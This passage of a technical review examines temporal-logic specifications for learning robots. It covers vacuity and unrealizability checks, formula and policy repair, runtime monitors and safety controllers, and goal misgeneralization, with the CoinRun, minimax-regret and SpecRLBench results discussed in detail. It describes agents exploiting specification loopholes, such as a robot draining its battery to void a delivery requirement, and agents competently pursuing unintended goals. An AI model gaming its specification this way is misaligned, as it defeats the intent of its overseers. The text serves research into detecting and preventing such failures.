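Assumptions about the environment can create loopholes too. Suppose a specification requires the robot to deliver its parcel if the battery never runs flat. The robot can satisfy it by driving in circles until the battery is empty. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and found that loopholes of this general kind were common. Their tool shows how a controller could force the environment to break an assumption.

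#### Showing where two formulas differ

If the owner is choosing between two formulas, a solver can find a sequence that satisfies one and violates the other. For the two readings of "until", it would return a sequence in which the vehicle stays on the road and never arrives. The owner only has to say whether that sequence is acceptable, and the software can discard the formula that misclassifies it. With many candidates, each answer could at best halve the list, so 10 questions might be enough for about 1,000 formulas. Prasad's teaching tool already uses sequences like this to explain mistakes.

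#### How much do the checks catch?

Automatic checks find many problems in specifications. Dokhanchi's checks flagged 19 of 87 formulas. Maoz and Shalom's benchmarks include 227 specifications that students wrote for Lego robots, and 40 of them were unrealizable. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites a 1997 report from IBM researchers that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) also found that vacuity was common in benchmark specifications, without comparing them with a model. Commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuity, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

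These figures don't measure the share of errors that the checks catch, because that would require knowing how many of the formulas that passed were wrong. The formula ¬gravel U goal can pass every check that needs no human judgement, yet it allows a robot to park on gravel once it reaches the goal. The formula is satisfiable, some sequences violate it, every part of it matters, and the robot can guarantee it on an ordinary map.

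### Repairing formulas and policies

Some repair methods can only make a formula stricter. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) describes AUTOSPEC, which refines a specification when a learner can't satisfy it often enough. It might shrink a target region that is too broad or add a missing waypoint. Every behaviour that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so the repair can't remove a requirement, even one that was wrong from the start.

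Repairing a formula that is too strong means weakening it. An engineer can start from an unrealizable core, and Dokhanchi and colleagues cite earlier methods that relax a formula when the robot can't satisfy it in its surroundings. Georgescu et al. (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, adapt a specification after a recorded run breaks its assumptions about the environment, and evaluate this on five small specifications, including a lift and a mine pump. These methods apply only when the task is impossible or an assumption fails. They don't detect an unnecessary rule that the robot can easily follow, such as avoiding gravel. Only a person or a contrary demonstration can reveal that mistake.

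A policy can also need repair when the formula is right. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, pair a learned policy with a safety controller. At each step, the controller checks whether a safe continuation exists after the policy's chosen action, and substitutes another action if there is none. The simplest version of the repair has three steps:

1. Run the policy and the controller together and record what they do.
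2. Retrain the policy on all the recordings so far.
3. Repeat until the controller no longer intervenes, or until a set number of rounds has passed.

Their full method also tries to preserve the policy's performance by training on the safe trajectories that the original policy was most likely to produce. They report that it works in several case studies, including a driving simulation with only an approximate model of the car.

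The paper's own formal definition of policy repair is also misspecified. It minimises how often the controller agrees with the policy, which would select the policy that needs the most corrections. The surrounding text makes clear that the goal is to maximise agreement.

If the safety rule is too strict, this kind of repair trains the policy to obey it, and the controller then stops making the interventions that might have exposed the mistake. The owner should therefore record the interventions and, before retraining, check where the policy and the controller disagreed.

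## Do hybrid methods reduce misgeneralization?

A robot with a correct formula and accurate detectors can still fail on a new map. Whether the formula helps depends on which part of the system causes the failure.

### Three failures on a new map

Suppose the delivery robot has to take parcels to a blue door. On every training map the door is at the eastern edge, but on the new map it is in the west. The delivery could go wrong in at least three ways:

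| Failure | In training | On the new map |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | The learner inferred reward C, which has no gravel penalty | The robot reaches the door by driving over gravel |
| Lack of capability | The reward was right, but no training map had such narrow alleys | The robot gets stuck in an alley |
| Unintended goal | The reward was right, but a policy of driving to the eastern edge earned just as much | The robot drives skilfully to the eastern edge |

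The last failure is goal misgeneralization, in which a system that behaved well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. It arises when the robot keeps using a policy it learned in training. A planner that computes a new policy for each map has no learned tendency to drive east, so if it heads for the wrong place, the error is in its reward or its model of the map. Wen's and Djeumou's methods mostly compute policies from known transition probabilities, so their experiments provide little evidence about goal misgeneralization.

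The failures also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward. Improving the world model reduces capability failures, but if the reward is biased, it also makes the system better at pursuing the wrong goal. Similarly, practice in narrow alleys might only help the delivery robot reach the wrong edge of the map more reliably.

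### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and it is the only way to earn points.

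In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. With the coin in random places, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin still ran into it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

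The reward was correct throughout. "Go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on every training level, so the rewards were no evidence for one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues compare this to reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

Different parts of one agent can learn different wrong targets. The CoinRun agent had a policy and a separate network, called the critic, that estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the policy took the agent through it all 114 times the agent got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

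Langosco and colleagues distinguish an unintended goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of a trajectory, that the agent is pursuing some reward or that it is following a policy without any goal. They suggest modeling the first with the maximum-entropy formula from IRL. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the true reward is low but the first explanation fits better. In a small grid, a trajectory to the goal's old position was about 8 million times more probable if the agent was pursuing a reward than if it had no goal. For a policy that got stuck after its starting point changed, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was only 7%.

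*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that demonstrated the correct order. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent still followed it and scored far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its own negative rewards.

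These examples show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

### How much variety is enough?

The obvious remedy is to train on some levels where the two goals require different behavior. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a smaller share of levels that separate the goals may not be enough. Suppose the return on each level is between 0 and 1, and the intended and wrong goals call for different behavior on a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then scores at most α below the best possible policy on average. Real training only gets within some ε of the optimum,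 so if α is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy.

In three maze tasks, agents given ordinary training on random levels pursued the wrong goal until enough levels distinguished it from the intended one. The threshold was about 10% of levels in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative is to minimise worst-case regret, as PAGAR does, but over levels instead of rewards. The reward is fixed, and an adversary chooses the levels. A delivery robot that always drives east has a tiny average loss if separating maps are rare. But its regret on one of those maps may be close to 1, so the adversary keeps choosing such maps until the policy changes. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has a return within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels in the same set.

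Existing algorithms only approximate this. They usually worked with much rarer separating levels than ordinary training needed, but failed when the adversary seldom or never found one. In one task, training with an adversary that estimated regret poorly did worse than ordinary training.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which unintended goals agents acquire. They trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, with either one target or two in succession, and then offered 108 agents choices between 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly coherent even where training had not determined them. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

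Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained a maze agent to find a yellow line, and that agent favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young can predict much of this from the training history, but so far only in simple mazes.

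A general proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also shows that good training results can't rule out misgeneralization. Two goals can have the same optimal policies in every training environment but very different ones elsewhere. In that case, a training method that can return any capable agent with optimal behaviour in training can return one that pursues the wrong goal. Like the CoinRun result, the theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

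### What a formula can and cannot fix

A formula can address the wrong-reward failure directly by ruling out rewards such as C, but only if the wrong reward leads to violations.

A formula helps much less when the robot lacks a capability. The automaton can supply memory the policy needs, such as whether the robot has already collected the coffee, but it doesn't teach the robot to steer through an alley.

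For an unintended goal, CoinRun itself is instructive. One could write its task as:

¬hazard U coin

A reward machine for this formula would give 10 points when it moves to the accepting state and 0 otherwise. Apart from the game's time limit, the agents already trained on this reward, and they learned to ignore the coin even though the formula is correct. Giving the policy the automaton's state as an extra input would probably not have helped, because during training the state stays the same until the agent reaches the coin.

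The same argument applies to a bonus such as Wen's or a loss such as Innes and Ramamoorthy's if a policy trains on it and then runs unchanged in new situations. The formula then scores behaviour only during training, so if two goals satisfy it equally well during training, it can't determine which one the policy learns.

A formula can, however, score behaviour on maps where nobody has given a demonstration. The regret method needs a reliable reward on the rare levels that distinguish the goals, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that one exists. A correct formula and accurate labels could provide that reward, at least for the parts of the task that the formula covers, which would make more varied training possible.

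#### Running the automaton on the new map

The automaton can also run while the robot works. If the delivery robot reaches the eastern edge and the automaton is still in Travelling, the software can detect that the robot hasn't finished. It can then stop the robot, request help or make a new plan.

How much a monitor can prevent depends on the formula. Entering gravel violates ¬gravel U goal immediately, but the wheels are already on the gravel by then, so the monitor has to predict the violation to prevent it. Driving east forever never produces a definite violation, so the monitor needs a deadline to recognise the failure.

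The robot also needs an alternative, because if its only policy is to drive east, restarting that policy repeats the mistake. A planner with a model of the map could find another route, and Zoellner and colleagues choose among several actions proposed by a learned policy.

But the network that predicts the outcomes of those actions learns from the same demonstrations. If the door was in the east in every demonstration, the network could learn to predict that driving east leads to the door. The automaton would then favour driving east even when the door was elsewhere. When the robot arrived, the detector would correctly report no door, but the network's next prediction could be wrong again.

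Quartey describes a similar limit for robots that plan from translated instructions. The plan is correct only relative to the translated formula, the robot's matching of words to objects, and the modelled effects of its actions. Monitoring also leaves the policy's goal unchanged. Shah and colleagues note that after detecting goal misgeneralization, someone still has to work out how to change or retrain the system.

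A person can sometimes find the problem before deployment by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees. In one case, the tree showed that an agent had learned a route for a fixed layout instead of the general task, and tests with the goal and lava in new places confirmed this. The agent got stuck in those tests, so by the definition above this looks more like a lack of capability than an unintended goal. Still, reading the task formula would not have exposed the problem, because the formula describes what the agent should do, not what it has learned.

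### Agents trained on many formulas

The most direct evidence about how policies trained on specifications generalize comes from *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 variants of simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks. Each agent learns one policy for many LTL formulas and then has to follow formulas it has never seen, without further training.

In the letter task, an agent moves around a grid with 12 different letters and must visit some while avoiding others. The zone task uses coloured regions and simulated robots, and in the arm task a seven-jointed arm must reach or avoid coloured regions. The table shows success rates on formulas like those in training, then on new, mostly longer formulas. Each rate is an average over five training runs with 100 trials each.

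| Method | What guides the policy | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The whole remaining formula | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | Subgoals from a heuristic search of the automaton | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-Embeddings | A learned summary of the automaton | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | A learned summary of a sequence of subgoals | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
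| GenZ-LTL | The current subgoal only | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

An exact formula doesn't guarantee that a policy will follow it. LTL2Action receives the entire remaining task and almost always fails on new formulas. GenZ-LTL does best, probably in part because software breaks the new formula into familiar subgoals and the policy handles only one at a time. But it is also the only one of the five methods that models safety constraints explicitly, so the comparison can't show how much the subgoals help. GenZ-LTL also comes from the same research group as the benchmark.

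The difference was larger on tasks that never end, such as repeatedly returning to two zones while avoiding two others. Across these tasks, GCRL-LTL broke a safety rule in 18% to 56% of runs, DeepLTL in 3% to 37%, and GenZ-LTL in at most 5%.

None of these figures measures goal misgeneralization. The letters and zones are placed at random in every episode, in both training and testing, so no fixed location can stand in for the real goal. This resembles CoinRun training with every coin placed at random. The scores also don't show why a run failed. With new formulas for the arm, RAD-Embeddings broke a rule in 2% of runs and didn't finish in another 23%, in which the arm may have been slow, stuck or heading for the wrong region.

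*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a sequence of logical conditions and lets it account for future subgoals. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses automata whose states carry more information about the remaining task. Both papers report better results than earlier methods, but they too target generalization to new formulas.

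#### Composing skills

Learned skills can also contain hidden assumptions. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has learned to go to a button. If a new formula forbids blue regions, the robot may still drive through one when using the old skill, because nothing in its training discouraged that.

Their solution is to learn skills that also record which propositions have changed along the way. The robot can then combine the skills' value estimates, taking the larger value for "or" and the smaller for "and". They prove that the combined skills satisfy the formula under certain assumptions, including deterministic movement and reachable goals. But the proof applies only to ideal value functions, and a neural network's estimates can be wrong in places the robot has not visited.

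#### Is the agent following the instruction?

León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) ran the closest existing test in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on about six instructions, such as "get gold" or "get something different from mud", and then gave them new instructions on maps with a choice of objects. Reliable instructions pointed to an object with a reward, and deceptive ones to an object with a penalty.

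An agent that ignores the instruction should earn about the same reward whether or not the instruction is reliable, while one that follows it should earn much more when it is reliable. Comparing the two cases separates obedience from general skill at collecting objects, which a single success rate can't do.

All the network designs did similarly well on the training instructions, but only some followed the new ones correctly. The best designs had image-processing layers that matched the layout of the grid. The agents had the same formal language and training rewards, so the formulas alone did not determine what they learned.

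But every agent in the experiment received formulas. No published study appears to measure goal misgeneralization with and without a formula.

### What the hybrid experiments leave open

Existing experiments on hybrid methods compare learners with and without a formula, but they mostly answer other questions.

One problem with comparing hybrid methods to learning from demonstrations alone is that the hybrid learner also gets a formula and usually a set of detectors. Better results may show that this extra information was useful, but someone spent time producing it and could have recorded more demonstrations instead, perhaps on a map chosen to show how to treat gravel. Giving both learners the same labels wouldn't fix this completely, because the formula also indicates which labels matter and in what order.

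The score often includes the same requirement as the formula, as in Wen's first experiment and the Warthog test, so a higher score may mean only that the learner followed a rule it was given. Zoellner and colleagues give every method the formula so that none has more information than the others, but success still means satisfying the formula, so they are comparing ways of using it.

Test maps also tend to resemble training maps. Wen's later experiment and the one with the simulated aircraft did test transfer, using new arrangements of objects. But in both, the designers gave the reward networks information about nearby objects and not map coordinates, so the networks couldn't represent "go to the eastern edge" or learn it as a substitute for "go to the blue door".

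The reported gains are still evidence that a correct rule helps a robot obey that rule, which is useful. Evidence that hybrid methods reduce misgeneralization would have to show that the formula also helps when deployment differs from training in ways its author did not think to cover.

### A fairer experiment

Such an experiment could use the blue door. In all the initial demonstrations, the door is at the eastern edge, so the goals "reach the blue door" and "reach the eastern edge" coincide. On the test maps, the door is somewhere else.

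The volunteers who help the robot don't know about this test. Each has the same number of hours for one kind of extra work:

| Group | Extra human work | Formula on the test map |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | Recording trips on maps of the volunteer's choice | None |
| Formula in training | Writing and checking a formula, and building its detectors | None |
| Formula throughout | The same | The automaton tracks progress and triggers replanning |

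The formula covers only gravel and collecting the parcel before leaving the depot, not the door or the eastern edge. All the learners get the same detector outputs, the same kind of network and the same amount of practice. The time spent on detectors counts against the formula groups, even though all the learners benefit from them.

Another group should get a formula that does mention the blue door. If only that group improves, formulas help with distinctions that their writers anticipate, and the experiment provides no evidence of a wider benefit. That would be the expected result if the formula affects learning only through its propositions.

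The researchers should record whether the robot goes to the door, the eastern edge or neither, and separately score how it handles gravel. They also need a baseline that ignores the door, since some robots will reach it by accident, as the CoinRun agents did with the coin.

When a robot goes to the eastern edge instead of the door, a planner can help researchers find the cause. They give the planner the learned reward and an accurate model of the test map. If its route also leads east, the learned reward is wrong. If the route leads to the door, the reward was good enough and the trained policy acquired an unintended goal.

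The experiment would need many separate training runs, because a thousand trips by one policy reveal little about what another run would produce. Suppose 50% of policies would go to the wrong place without a formula and 30% would with one. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, takes about 90 independently trained policies per group. Training that many is feasible in small simulated mazes, and a few of the policies could then run on a physical robot.
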